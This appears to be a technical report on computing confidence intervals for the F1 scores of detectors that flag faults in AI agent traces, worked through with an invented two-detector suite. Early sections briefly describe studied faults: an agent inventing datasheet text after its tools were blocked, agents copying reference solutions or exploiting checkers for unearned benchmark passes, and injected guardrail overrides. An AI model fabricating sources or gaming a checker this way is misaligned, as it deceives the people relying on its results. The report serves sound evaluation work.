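# Confidence intervals for detector F1 scores in small agent-evaluation suites

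## What a detector's F1 score measures and what an interval adds

An AI agent is a language model that works through a job in many steps, calling tools such as a search function or a code interpreter. A detector labels the record of what an agent did as positive (a fault is present) or negative. It may be a hand-written rule, a trained classifier or another language model. Evaluators commonly summarize a detector's quality with a single number, the F1 score, computed on a fixed set of labelled records. In agent evaluation, that set often holds only a few dozen records, many of them from repeated attempts at the same job, and the score is often close to 1. A confidence interval is a range around the score that allows for chance in the makeup of the set. The textbook methods for calculating one are least reliable under these conditions.

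Papers use different terms for the parts of such an evaluation, so this report defines its own. A task is the job the agent receives. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, and a task may have several runs. A case is one item that the detector labels once, which may be the whole record of a run (its trace) or a single step of it. The suite is the fixed set of labelled cases used to score the detector. A cluster is a group of cases that share a task, run or template, so their outcomes tend to agree.

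### What detectors look for

Some faults leave the final answer looking right. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) built an agent that looks up values in electronic component datasheets, and found that one model returned correct values without ever opening the datasheet. A setting that forced well-formed answers had blocked the model's tool calls, but it filled in the form anyway and invented the source text. Comparing the value with the datasheet cannot expose this silent failure, so their detector ignores the value and checks the log of tool calls. It flags a run if the agent never navigated the document, or if it did but used neither text search nor table extraction, the tools needed to check the value again.

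An unearned pass is a run that gets full marks from a benchmark's automatic checker although the agent did not properly solve the task. The agent may have copied the reference solution from the project's version history, or the checker may have accepted incomplete work. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) look for unearned passes with a fixed scan followed by a chain of language models. The scan marks suspicious events, such as contact with outside hosts. One model then labels the run, a second tries to overturn that label, and another decides if the two disagree.

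Evaluators can also cause the faults themselves. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, placed interceptors between agents and the resources they call. An interceptor might delay a tool's response by about 15 seconds, corrupt its content, or override a guardrail so a forbidden request goes through. The detector gets the resulting trace with all marks of the injection removed.

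### Why the suites are small

The most obvious reason is the length of the traces. Zhang and colleagues' traces have a median length of about 108,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), and the longest has about 638,000. Labeling a trace reliably requires reading a good part of it.

Labelling agent traces takes many hours. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared what earlier collections had cost to label. For TRAIL, a collection of 148 traces, one person spent an average of 35 minutes on each trace and four more rounds of checking took 20 minutes each, for a total of 115 person-minutes, or about $38 a trace at $20 an hour. For Who&When, another collection, three experts spent 84.3 person-hours on 184 traces. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports about 346 expert-hours for 289 runs, each labelled by three people.

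Large studies can therefore rely on small validation samples. Luo and colleagues applied their chain of judges to 3,810 passing runs, but two of the authors validated it by hand on only 39. The two agreed on 34 when classifying runs as legitimate or unearned, and on 31 when they also had to separate deliberate exploitation from other unearned passes. The automatic verdict matched the human one on all 31. This is encouraging, but the comparison excluded the eight disputed runs, which were presumably harder to judge.

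Planting faults avoids most of the labelling. As *AgenTracer* (2025) describes, when a program introduces a fault into a run known to be good, the location of the decisive error is known by construction. This makes it easy to produce many labelled cases, but they may still come from few tasks. Zhang and colleagues have 275 traces, 250 with a fault and 25 without, from five systems with five inputs each. Every input recurs in eleven traces, once for each of ten fault types and once clean. Ma and colleagues also generate the tasks together with their answers, so another label takes almost no work. Even so, their 5,200 traces come from 200 distinct tasks, or 26 traces per task.

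Planting failures has another limitation, which adding more cases does not remove. Ye and Lin planted 50 silent failures, two for each of 25 datasheet values. Their detector caught all 50 and raised no flag on 207 clean cases, so its F1 on these counts is exactly 1. But they planted the failures by withholding the tools whose absence triggers the detector's rules. Ye and Lin call this recall by construction and say they have not measured how well the detector catches runs that use their tools and still answer wrongly.

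### From four counts to one score

An invented example suite has twelve tasks, six with a planted fault and six clean. The agent runs each task five times, and each run yields one case. This makes 60 cases, 30 positive and 30 negative, grouped by task into twelve clusters of five. Two detectors label all of them.

| Tasks | Cases | Detector A flags | Detector B flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tasks with a planted fault | 25 | 25 | 25 |
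| One further task with a planted fault | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Five clean tasks | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| One further clean task | 5 | 2 | 0 |

A confusion matrix sorts cases by their true label and the detector's label. Flagged faulty cases are true positives (TP), and unflagged ones are false negatives (FN), or misses. Flagged clean cases are false positives (FP), or false alarms, and unflagged ones are true negatives (TN). Detector A has 27 true positives, 3 misses, 2 false alarms and 28 true negatives. All three misses are in one faulty task, and both false alarms are in one clean task. Detector B has 30 true positives, 30 true negatives and no errors.

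Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are faulty. Recall is the share of faulty cases that the detector flags. For Detector A:

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 27/29 = 0.931

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 27/30 = 0.900

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to an expression in three of the four counts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 54/59 = 0.915

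Detector B scores 1 on all three measures. People prefer the harmonic mean to an ordinary average because it stays close to the smaller of the two values. A detector with perfect precision that finds one fault in ten has an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average of its precision and recall is 0.55.

The F1 formula deliberately leaves out true negatives because faults are often rare. If one case in 100 were faulty, a detector that never raised a flag would be right 99 times in 100. Anglin (2026) points out in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that accuracy is a poor measure in such a situation. Anglin also warns that F1 alone can hide high precision with low recall, or the reverse, so precision and recall are worth reporting beside it.

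F1 also depends on the mix of faulty and clean cases in the suite. If a detector catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of clean cases, its F1 is about 0.92 on a suite that is half faulty. Among real runs of which one in 100 is faulty, the same detector raises more than five false alarms for every fault it catches, and its F1 falls to about 0.26. On a suite made up mostly of faults, even a detector that flags everything gets a high F1. It would reach 0.95 on the 275 traces of Zhang and colleagues if the task were only to detect whether a fault was present. Their own results don't have this problem because they score whether the detector names the fault type and report the clean traces separately. On the invented suite, which is evenly split, flagging everything gives 0.67. An interval around F1 assumes the suite's mix and does not correct for its effect on the score.

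### What an interval adds

Detector A's 0.915 is an estimate. If the agent's runs had gone a little differently, or the suite had included other tasks, the number of errors would probably have changed, and the score with it. The same is true of Detector B, despite its perfect score. A detector that misses one fault in 50 will still catch 30 out of 30 more than half the time, if the cases are independent.

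A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals should contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The procedure's coverage is the share of samples in which they actually do. Measuring coverage requires knowing the true value, so Anglin uses simulation. This involves fixing a true recall of, say, 0.8, drawing many samples of a given size, computing an interval from each and counting how many contain 0.8. If coverage is well under 95%, the intervals are too narrow and users will trust their scores more than they should. Coverage well above 95% is safer, but the intervals are wider than the data require.

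Recall has several established interval procedures because it is a proportion of a known number of faulty cases. One is the Wilson interval, the set of true rates that a score test would not reject given the observed count. An interval for F1 is harder to calculate because F1 combines precision and recall, and its denominator depends on the number of false alarms, which varies by chance. Anglin concludes that the formulas for a binomial proportion (a number of successes in independent trials with equal chances) do not apply to F1 as they stand. Agent evaluators will recognize the study's conditions, which were small samples, scores near 1, and texts nested within writers, much as runs are nested within tasks. In an informal search of psychology articles that used language models and reported such scores, Anglin found that fewer than half gave a measure of uncertainty.

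An interval of this kind accounts only for sampling error, not for incorrect labels or for planted faults that poorly represent the faults that matter.

### This set of tasks or the tasks it stands for

The definition of coverage refers to repeated samples but doesn't specify what to repeat. For the invented suite, one could run the same twelve tasks again, five times each, or draw twelve new tasks and run those. The two choices give different true values and different amounts of chance in the score.

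In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) build a statistical model of benchmark evaluations that distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, calls them benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's fixed questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also have to account for the selection of the questions. Two models may therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when the data are insufficient to distinguish them on the population. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had already treated an evaluation's questions as a random draw from an unseen, infinite "super-population".

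*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives an extreme example of how much a score's uncertainty can depend on whether it is an estimate for a fixed benchmark or for the population of problems. Suppose a model always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the other half. Its score is exactly one half every time the evaluation is repeated, so there is no sampling noise for the fixed benchmark. The uncertainty for the population is considerable, because another draw of problems could easily contain more that the model never solves.

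Pooling all runs as if they were independent cases gives an interval of the wrong width, whether the aim is to estimate performance on new tasks or on the same fixed tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) examined 14 systems on programming problems, with five runs per problem and 495 runs per system. For the median system, the interval from pooled runs was too narrow by a factor of about two for new problems and too wide by about the same factor for the same fixed problems. These figures are for the share of correct programs, not F1, but a detector suite with five runs per task has the same structure.

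The right target depends on how the score will be used. Ye recommends the fixed set for reporting on a published benchmark or comparing two models on identical problems, and the population when the problems represent a class of tasks. By that standard, the claim that Detector B did better than Detector A on these twelve tasks concerns the fixed set. Someone who wants to run either detector on next month's agents needs an estimate for the population, and for that purpose the sample is six faulty tasks and six clean ones, however many times the agent ran each.

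Using the population target also assumes that the suite's tasks resemble a random draw from future tasks, which no formula can guarantee. Often the tasks were not drawn at random. Ye and Lin picked their 25 datasheet values by hand to exercise their checks, and they say that these values are not a representative sample of what datasheets contain. An interval computed from such a suite applies to a population of tasks like the chosen ones, and deciding how closely that population matches real use requires judgement about the tasks.

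## How Wilson intervals behave with few cases and high rates

Standard interval methods apply directly to recall if the cases are independent. Suppose for now that each faulty case in the invented suite comes from a different, randomly drawn task, so that outcomes are independent and the number of hits follows a binomial distribution. With n faulty cases and a true recall of p, the chance of a perfect score is p^n, which is enough to answer most questions about detectors that make no errors.

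### The Wald interval

A proportion from n independent cases has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. Nobody knows the true rate, so the Wald interval uses the observed proportion p̂ in its place:

p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For a 95% interval z is 1.96, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

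Detector A found 27 of 30 faults. Its standard error is 0.055 and its Wald interval runs from 0.793 to 1.007, although recall cannot exceed 1. Detector B found all 30, so its estimated recall p̂ is 1, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, and its Wald interval runs from 1 to 1. The interval would be the same after three hits out of three. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, call the first defect overshoot and the second degeneracy.

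Cutting the Wald interval off at 1 fixes overshoot. Degeneracy is a worse problem, because after a perfect score the interval contains only the value 1. A detector with a true recall of 0.95 gets 30 out of 30 in 21% of samples, and the interval misses the true recall in all of them. At a true recall of 0.99, 74% of samples have perfect scores, and coverage is only 26%. For any fixed number of cases, coverage falls towards zero as the true recall approaches 1.

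Larger suites do not reliably improve the Wald interval's coverage. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated this coverage for a true rate of 0.005. The interval for the hit rate mirrors the interval for the miss rate, so their figures also apply to a recall of 0.995. Coverage climbs slowly to 0.945 at 591 cases, then drops to 0.792 at 592, because from that size on the interval excludes the true rate after a single miss as well as after none.

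Textbooks usually warn against the Wald interval in extreme cases, and a common condition for using it is that the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least five. A detector with a recall of 0.95 would need at least 100 faulty cases to meet this condition. Brown and colleagues show that coverage can still be as low as 0.87 in large samples that meet it. An evaluator also can't check the condition without knowing the true rate.

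### Inverting the score test

Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, avoided the substitution that causes the trouble. His interval comes from a score test, which takes a candidate value p for the true rate and divides the gap between p̂ and p by the standard error that would hold if p were correct. The test rejects p if the result is larger than z in either direction. The Wilson interval contains every p that the test does not reject:

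(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² p(1 − p)/n

Writing k for z²/n and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation for the two limits:

(1 + k)p² − (2p̂ + k)p + p̂² = 0

Its solutions are:

p = [p̂ + k/2 ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + k/(4n))] / (1 + k)

For Detector A, the Wilson interval is 0.744 to 0.965. The lower limit is 0.156 below the observed 0.900, and the upper limit is 0.065 above it. The interval is asymmetric because the standard error is largest at a true rate of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. If the true recall were 0.744, scores would vary enough from sample to sample that 27 hits would not be very surprising. Three misses would be hard to explain at a true recall of 0.98, because scores would hardly vary.

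The centre of the interval is a weighted average of p̂ and one half:

centre = p̂ × n/(n + z²) + ½ × z²/(n + z²)

The centre of a Wilson interval is the proportion you would get by adding z² imaginary cases to the sample, half of them hits and half misses. At 95% confidence, z² is 3.84, so this adds about two hits and two misses. The imaginary cases make up 11% of the total when there are 30 real cases and 39% when there are six. Detector A, with 30 real cases, has an interval centred on 0.855.

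The simpler Agresti-Coull interval adds exactly two hits and two misses, then applies the Wald formula. Anglin prefers it because it is easy to calculate. For 30 out of 30, its lower limit is 0.862, somewhat more conservative than Wilson's, but its upper limit can still exceed 1.

### Perfect scores

When p̂ is 1, the condition for the limits becomes (1 − p)² = z² p(1 − p)/n. One solution is p = 1, the upper limit. Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives the other:

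lower limit = n/(n + z²)

Detector B caught all 30 faults, but the lower limit of its 95% Wilson interval is 30/33.84, or 0.886, so the result is compatible with a detector that misses about one fault in nine.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. Its lower limit is the hit rate at which the observed number of hits or more would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the hit rate at which the observed number or fewer would. After a perfect score on n cases, the lower limit is the nth root of 0.025.

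| Hits | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 0.793 to 1.007 | 0.744 to 0.965 | 0.735 to 0.979 |
| 29 of 30 | 0.902 to 1.031 | 0.833 to 0.994 | 0.828 to 0.999 |
| 30 of 30 | 1 to 1 | 0.886 to 1 | 0.884 to 1 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 to 1 | 0.722 to 1 | 0.692 to 1 |
| 6 of 6 | 1 to 1 | 0.610 to 1 | 0.541 to 1 |

The two lower limits nearly agree for 30 cases but differ by 0.07 for six. The invented suite has only six faulty tasks, so six is a realistic number of cases if the five runs of each task nearly always give the same result.

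The Wilson limit is the more optimistic of the two because the normal approximation underestimates how often a perfect score occurs in a very small sample. A two-sided 95% interval should leave 2.5% on each side. But if the true recall were equal to the Wilson lower limit, a perfect score would occur 2.7% of the time with 30 cases, 3.9% with 10 and 5.1% with six. At a true recall of 0.6, just below the Wilson limit for six cases, the interval contains the true recall only 91% of the time, because it excludes 0.6 after zero hits or one as well as after a perfect score.

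This optimism disappears as the sample grows. When the true rate equals the Wilson limit, the chance of a perfect score is (1 + z²/n)^(−n), which falls towards e^(−z²), or 2.1%. With 46 or more cases, the Wilson limit after a perfect score is slightly lower than the Clopper-Pearson limit.

For samples of up to 40 cases, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, and call the choice a matter of taste. The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian interval that starts from a prior distribution favouring rates near 0 and 1, updates it with the data, and cuts 2.5% off each end of the updated distribution. For a detector without errors, the choice matters more than their advice suggests. In their table, the Jeffreys lower limit for 30 out of 30 is 0.920, but a detector with that true recall would get a perfect score about 8% of the time. They noticed the problem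 and offer a modified version that gives the same lower limit as Clopper-Pearson after a perfect score. Software that uses the unmodified version gives the higher limit.

### The dip in coverage near 1

With 30 cases there are only 31 possible scores, and so 31 possible Wilson intervals. Coverage at a given true recall is the total probability of the scores whose intervals contain that recall, so it can be calculated exactly, without simulation. Coverage jumps when the true recall crosses an endpoint of an interval. No method based on the count alone can avoid such jumps entirely.

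The following table gives the exact coverage of nominal 95% intervals for 30 independent cases.

| True recall | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.809 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
| 0.95 | 0.782 | 0.939 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 0.260 | 0.964 | 0.997 |
| 0.995 | 0.140 | 0.860 | 0.990 |

The Wilson interval's coverage stays close to 95% until the last row, where the true recall is 0.995. It drops there because the interval's upper limit after one miss is 0.994, just below the true recall. The interval therefore contains the true recall only when the detector misses no cases, which happens in 86% of samples.

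Brown and colleagues found that the dip exists for every sample size. Its position follows from the score test. If m = n(1 − p) is the expected number of misses and p is close to 1, the variance of the number of misses is also about m, so the test rejects p after one miss when (1 − m)² is larger than z²m. The boundary is the smaller solution of m² − (2 + z²)m + 1 = 0, which is 0.1765. At a true rate just above 1 − 0.1765/n, one miss is enough for the interval to exclude the true rate, so coverage is the chance of no misses, about e^(−0.1765), or 0.838. With exactly 30 cases it is 0.837. At a true rate just below the boundary, the interval after one miss includes the true rate, and coverage jumps to 0.986.

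All the errors in the dip occur because the upper limit is too low, which makes a detector that misses one fault in 200 look slightly worse than it is. The lower limit cannot be too high there, since even a perfect score gives a lower limit of 0.886. Errors in this direction are less harmful when deciding whether to rely on a detector, but they matter in a comparison that uses the upper limit to rule a detector out.

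Brown and colleagues also correct the interval after one miss by replacing its upper limit with 1 − 0.051/n, which is 0.998 for 30 cases. They make a similar change after two misses. The number 0.051 comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events better than the normal does. It is the expected number of misses at which a detector would have a 95% chance of making none. They found that the original interval needs no correction when the rate is not close to 0 or 1. In large samples with at least one expected miss and one expected hit, its coverage does not drop below about 0.92, compared with 0.86 for the Wald interval.

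### A guarantee or a narrower interval

If the cases are independent, a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval always has at least 95% coverage. Agresti and Min (2001), in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, point out that the traditional definition of a confidence interval requires this at every possible true rate. A nominal 95% Wilson interval does not meet that definition because its coverage falls below 95% at some true rates.

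Statisticians disagree about how much the guarantee matters. Brown and colleagues called the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and advised against it unless a guarantee is strictly required. In a comment printed with their article, George Casella objected that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta, in another comment, rejected the premise that too much coverage is as bad as too little. Brown and colleagues replied that most statistical models are only approximately true. They argued that a user who reads "95%" as "about 95%" in every other application has no reason to insist on "at least 95%" here.

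Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider because they guarantee coverage. For Detector A, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.244 wide, about 10% wider than the Wilson interval at 0.222. Part of the extra width comes from capping the chance of error at 2.5% on each side separately. With 30 cases and a true recall above 0.884, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit can never exceed the true recall. The interval can then miss the true recall only when its upper limit is too low, so actual coverage is at least 97.5%.

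Inverting a single two-sided test also guarantees coverage, and Agresti and Min show that it gives less conservative intervals than Clopper-Pearson, which inverts two one-sided tests. Casella, Corcoran and Mehta all favoured an interval of this kind, developed by Blyth and Still and refined by Casella. Corcoran and Mehta calculated that with 25 cases it is on average even shorter than the Wilson interval when the true rate is above 0.9. In the middle of the range it is longer, by up to 10% according to Brown and colleagues. It needs special software, but the comparison makes the objection that guaranteed coverage means wide intervals much weaker for high recalls.

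For perfect scores, the dispute over Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals matters little in practice. With 30 cases, their lower limits differ by 0.002. With six, they differ a lot, but the wider Clopper-Pearson interval is needed there because the Wilson limit allows twice the intended 2.5% error on that side. The Clopper-Pearson guarantee holds only for binomial counts, however, so runs that share a task can invalidate it as easily as they invalidate the Wilson interval.

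### One-sided bounds and the rule of three

Often an evaluator only needs to know how low the recall might be. They can then put the whole 5% error probability on one side and report a lower bound, using a z of 1.645 instead of 1.96. Liu and Kott, in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, describe a similar need at the US tax authority, which checks samples of its taxpayer services for accuracy. The accuracy rates can be close to 1, and reviewers may want to know the lower bound.

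The one-sided Wilson bound after a perfect score is still n/(n + z²), but z² is now 2.71. For 30 cases, this gives 0.917, while the exact bound, which solves p^30 = 0.05, is 0.905. If the true recall lies between these bounds, the detector gets a perfect score in between 5% and 7.5% of samples, and each time the Wilson bound is above the true recall. With 10 cases, the Wilson bound is 0.787 and the exact bound is 0.741. With six, the Wilson bound is 0.689 and the exact bound is 0.607, and a detector whose true recall equals the Wilson bound would get a perfect score 10.7% of the time.

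Adding cases removes the error in the two-sided interval but not the error in the one-sided bound. If the true rate equals the one-sided Wilson bound, the chance of a perfect score falls towards e^(−2.71), or 6.7%, as the number of cases grows, so it never reaches 5%.

A good two-sided interval does not always give good one-sided bounds. Brown and colleagues explain that errors at the two ends can offset each other, leaving total coverage about right. In Liu and Kott's calculations for 30 cases, the Wilson lower bound tends to have more than 95% coverage at high true rates. The excess optimism after a perfect score is therefore confined to a narrow range of true rates, but it does apply when a detector makes no errors in an evaluation.

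Methods designed for one-sided use do not solve the problem either. Liu and Kott got the best overall results from a bound by Tony Cai and one of their own, which both correct for the skewness of the binomial distribution. After 30 hits out of 30, however, their formulas put Cai's bound at 0.935 and their own at 0.929, both higher than Wilson's. A detector with a true recall of 0.93 gets a perfect score on 30 cases 11% of the time. When a detector has made no errors, the exact bound is safer and easier to calculate.

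The highest miss rate compatible with n hits out of n is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. This gives the rule of three, which says that after n cases without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. For 30 cases the rule gives 0.100 and the exact formula 0.095. For six it gives 0.500 instead of 0.393. The rule always gives a higher bound than the exact formula, but the difference is large only when n is very small. The rule also applies to false alarms. Detector B raised none on 30 clean cases, so the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 10%.

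An evaluator can use the same formula to work out how many cases to collect. Claiming at least 0.95 recall with 95% confidence requires 59 independent faulty cases with no misses, and claiming at least 0.99 requires 299. If the detector misses one case, the 0.95 claim requires 93.

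## From a proportion to F1

Putting F1 into the Wilson formula, with F1 in place of p̂ and the size of the suite in place of n, does not give the correct interval, even though F1 lies between 0 and 1 as recall does. For Detector A, it gives 0.818 to 0.963, while the correct Wilson interval, worked out below, is 0.811 to 0.964. The two are close only because half the cases in the invented suite are faulty.

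### Why the shortcut fails

If an evaluator adds 270 clean cases to the suite and Detector A flags none of them, its F1 stays at 0.915 because true negatives do not enter the formula. The 27 hits and five errors that determine the score are also unchanged, so the score is no more certain than before. But n has risen from 60 to 330, so the shortcut's interval narrows to 0.880 to 0.941, less than half its former width.

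The error can be just as large with real counts. Lam and colleagues tested BERT, an older language model from Google, on finding suggestions among 833 posts from a software forum. It had 77 true positives, 44 false positives, 10 false negatives and 702 true negatives, for an F1 of 0.740. The shortcut gives 0.710 to 0.769 on these counts. Lam and colleagues used one of their Wilson methods and got 0.669 to 0.801, an interval more than twice as wide.

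The Wilson formula still gives the wrong interval when n excludes the true negatives. Detector A has 32 cases that are not true negatives and an F1 of 0.915, for which the formula gives 0.769 to 0.972. This interval is too wide because a binomial proportion needs successes that occur independently of each other, and F1 counts each true positive twice. In detector A's score of 54/59, the 54 is 27 true positives counted double.

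More generally, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out that most standard error bars rely on the central limit theorem, which concerns averages of independent values, and that F1 is not such an average. In *Position*, their paper on error bars for small language-model benchmarks, they also note that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models gave no confidence intervals for metrics like F1.

### The share of relevant cases that are right

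A relevant case is one that is faulty, flagged or both. The relevant cases are therefore the true positives, false positives and false negatives, and v will stand for their number. F* is the share of them that are true positives:

F* = TP / (TP + FP + FN) = TP / v

*An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (Hand, Christen and Kirielle, 2020) proposed F* because it is easy to interpret, not for use in confidence intervals. Precision and recall each estimate a probability, but their average does not, and some researchers were uneasy about using it. F* is the proportion of relevant cases that a detector gets right, and other fields had long used it as the Jaccard coefficient. Detector A was right on 27 of 32 relevant cases, so its F* is 0.844.

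F1 follows from F* alone:

F1 = 2F* / (1 + F*)

F1 always rises when F* rises, so both measures rank detectors in the same order, and any interval for F* converts into an interval for F1.

Lam and colleagues use this to reduce F1 to a binomial proportion. If each case independently becomes a true positive, false positive, false negative or true negative, with the same four probabilities, then each case that is not a true negative is a true positive with probability F*, independently of the others. Given that there are v such cases, the number of true positives is therefore binomial, with v trials and success probability F*.

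The number of relevant cases, v, varies from sample to sample. A method with at least 95% coverage for every possible value of v, such as Clopper-Pearson, also has at least 95% coverage when v varies.

The binomial model does not quite fit a suite whose author chose the numbers of faulty and clean cases in advance. It allows the number of faulty cases to vary, but in the invented suite hits and misses must add up to 30. Fixing the numbers removes one source of random variation, so the model slightly overestimates the uncertainty. For Detector A, the approximate standard error of F1 is 0.038 under the binomial model and 0.037 with 30 faulty and 30 clean cases fixed.

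Anglin is right to object to using binomial formulas directly for F1, but this does not rule out applying them to F* and then converting the limits to F1.

### The indirect method

Lam and colleagues call this conversion the Wilson indirect method. For Detector A it takes three steps:

1. Count the relevant cases and the true positives among them: 27 of 32.
2. Calculate the Wilson interval for that proportion: 0.682 to 0.931.
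3. Convert each limit with 2F*/(1 + F*): 0.811 to 0.964.

The final interval contains the true F1 exactly when the interval in step 2 contains the true F*, so the two have the same coverage, including the dip near 1 that affects every Wilson interval. Converting Clopper-Pearson limits the same way gives an F1 interval of 0.804 to 0.973.

Both intervals treat the 32 relevant cases as independent, but Detector A made all five of its errors on two tasks, so the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals show.

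### The variance of F1 and the direct method

The other approach works on F1 itself and needs its standard error, which the delta method approximates. If F* changes by a small amount, F1 changes by roughly that amount times the slope of the conversion, which is 2/(1 + F*)². The standard error of F1 is then roughly this slope times the standard error of F*. For Detector A, the slope is 0.588 and the standard error of F* is 0.064, so the standard error of F1 is about 0.038.

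Written in terms of F1, the variance is:

variance of F1 ≈ F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1)² / (2v)

This formula also explains why the shortcut worked so well on the invented suite. When F1 is close to 1, the variance is about (1 − F1)/(2v), while the shortcut uses about (1 − F1)/n. The two agree when n is twice v, which nearly holds when half the suite is faulty and the detector makes few errors. In a suite with many clean cases, n is much larger than 2v, so the shortcut's interval is too narrow.

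Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a Wald interval for F1, which for Detector A is 0.841 to 0.989. Like the Wald interval for recall, it can extend above 1 and has zero width after a perfect score. Researchers still use the delta method for F1 intervals. *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening*, a study of automatically screening research abstracts, used a Python library's implementation of it.

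Yuan and Jiang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Evaluation of Data Mining*, avoid the zero width by adding a small amount to the estimated variance. They call this a blurring correction and derive it from the idea behind the Agresti-Coull interval. For Detector B, their formula gives 0.889 to 1.111. The lower limit is cautious, but the upper limit exceeds 1, the highest possible F1.

The Wilson direct method of Lam and colleagues avoids both defects. It applies Wilson's score test to F1 itself, with F as the candidate value and F̂ as the observed score. The limits satisfy:

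(F̂ − F)² = z² F(1 − F)(2 − F)² / (2v)

With k = z²/v, this becomes an equation of the fourth degree:

kF⁴ − 5kF³ + 2(4k + 1)F² − 4(k + F̂)F + 2F̂² = 0

An equation of this degree can have up to four solutions, and an interval needs exactly two. Lam and colleagues prove that there are two by rewriting the left side as 2(F − F̂)² − kF(1 − F)(2 − F)². If F̂ lies strictly between 0 and 1, this expression is positive at F = 0 and F = 1 but negative at F = F̂, so it crosses zero at least once on each side of F̂. If k is below 16/11, the curve bends upwards everywhere and cannot cross zero more than twice. At 95% confidence, three or more relevant cases are enough to meet this condition. If F̂ is exactly 0 or 1, it is one of the two solutions.

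For Detector A, the direct method gives an interval of 0.797 to 0.963. Its upper limit is almost the same as the indirect method's, but its lower limit is 0.014 lower. Lam and colleagues found that with few relevant cases, the indirect interval is shorter when F1 is high and the direct interval is shorter when F1 is low. Both had coverage close to 95% in their simulations. The indirect method is therefore the better choice for detectors with scores near 1. It is also easier to calculate and needs only one relevant case.

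### When the detector makes no errors

If a detector makes no errors, every relevant case is a true positive and the lower Wilson limit for F* is v/(v + z²). Converting it gives:

lower limit for F1 = 2v / (2v + z²) = v / (v + z²/2)

At 95% confidence, z²/2 is 1.92. Detector B has 30 relevant cases, so its Wilson lower limit is 30/31.92, or 0.940. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit is 2/(1 + 40^(1/v)), where v is the number of relevant cases, or 0.939 for Detector B. With six relevant cases, the limits are further apart, at 0.757 for Wilson and 0.702 for Clopper-Pearson.

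The shortcut gives n/(n + z²), which for 60 cases is also 0.940. The two limits match exactly whenever a detector makes no errors on a suite where half the cases are faulty, because n is then 2v. With 300 clean cases instead of 30, the shortcut would raise the limit to 0.988, although v would still be 30.

Detector B's lower limit was 0.886 for recall and 0.940 for F1, both based on the same 30 hits out of 30. The F1 limit is higher without any additional evidence because F1 counts each hit twice. Near 1, converting the proportion to F1 therefore roughly halves the distance from a perfect score. An F1 of 0.940 still means that about one relevant case in nine is an error.

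### Bayesian intervals

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, also called credible intervals, for F1. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the prior. Their prior treats every combination of probabilities for the four cells of the confusion matrix as equally likely. Combining this prior with the observed counts is equivalent to adding one imaginary case to each cell, and gives a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for probabilities that add up to 1. Their code draws 2,000 sets of probabilities from this distribution, calculates F1 for each set and takes the middle 95% of the results.

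Because F1 depends only on F*, we can get the same interval more simply from the distribution of F*. Under this prior, the updated distribution of F* is a beta distribution with parameters TP + 1 and FP + FN + 2, which again do not include true negatives. Software from the Idiap Research Institute (2023) accordingly takes only TP, FP and FN to calculate a distribution for F1.

The prior has a noticeable effect in small suites. It adds one imaginary hit and two imaginary errors, one of each kind. For Detector B, the resulting interval is 0.912 to 0.996, which excludes the detector's actual score. Idiap also offers the Jeffreys prior, which adds only half a case to each cell. This raises the lower limit to 0.940, the same as the Wilson limit to three decimals, and the upper limit to just under 1.

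Anglin also adds imaginary cases, but to fix a problem with the bootstrap. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the observed cases, with replacement, and measures how much the score varies between them. After a perfect score, every new sample is also perfect, so the interval has no width. Anglin puts one or two imaginary cases in each cell before resampling, so some of the new samples contain errors.

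The following table compares 95% intervals for F1 on the invented suite, with all cases treated as independent.

| Method | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Wald, with the delta-method variance | 0.841 to 0.989 | 1 to 1 |
| Wilson, indirect | 0.811 to 0.964 | 0.940 to 1 |
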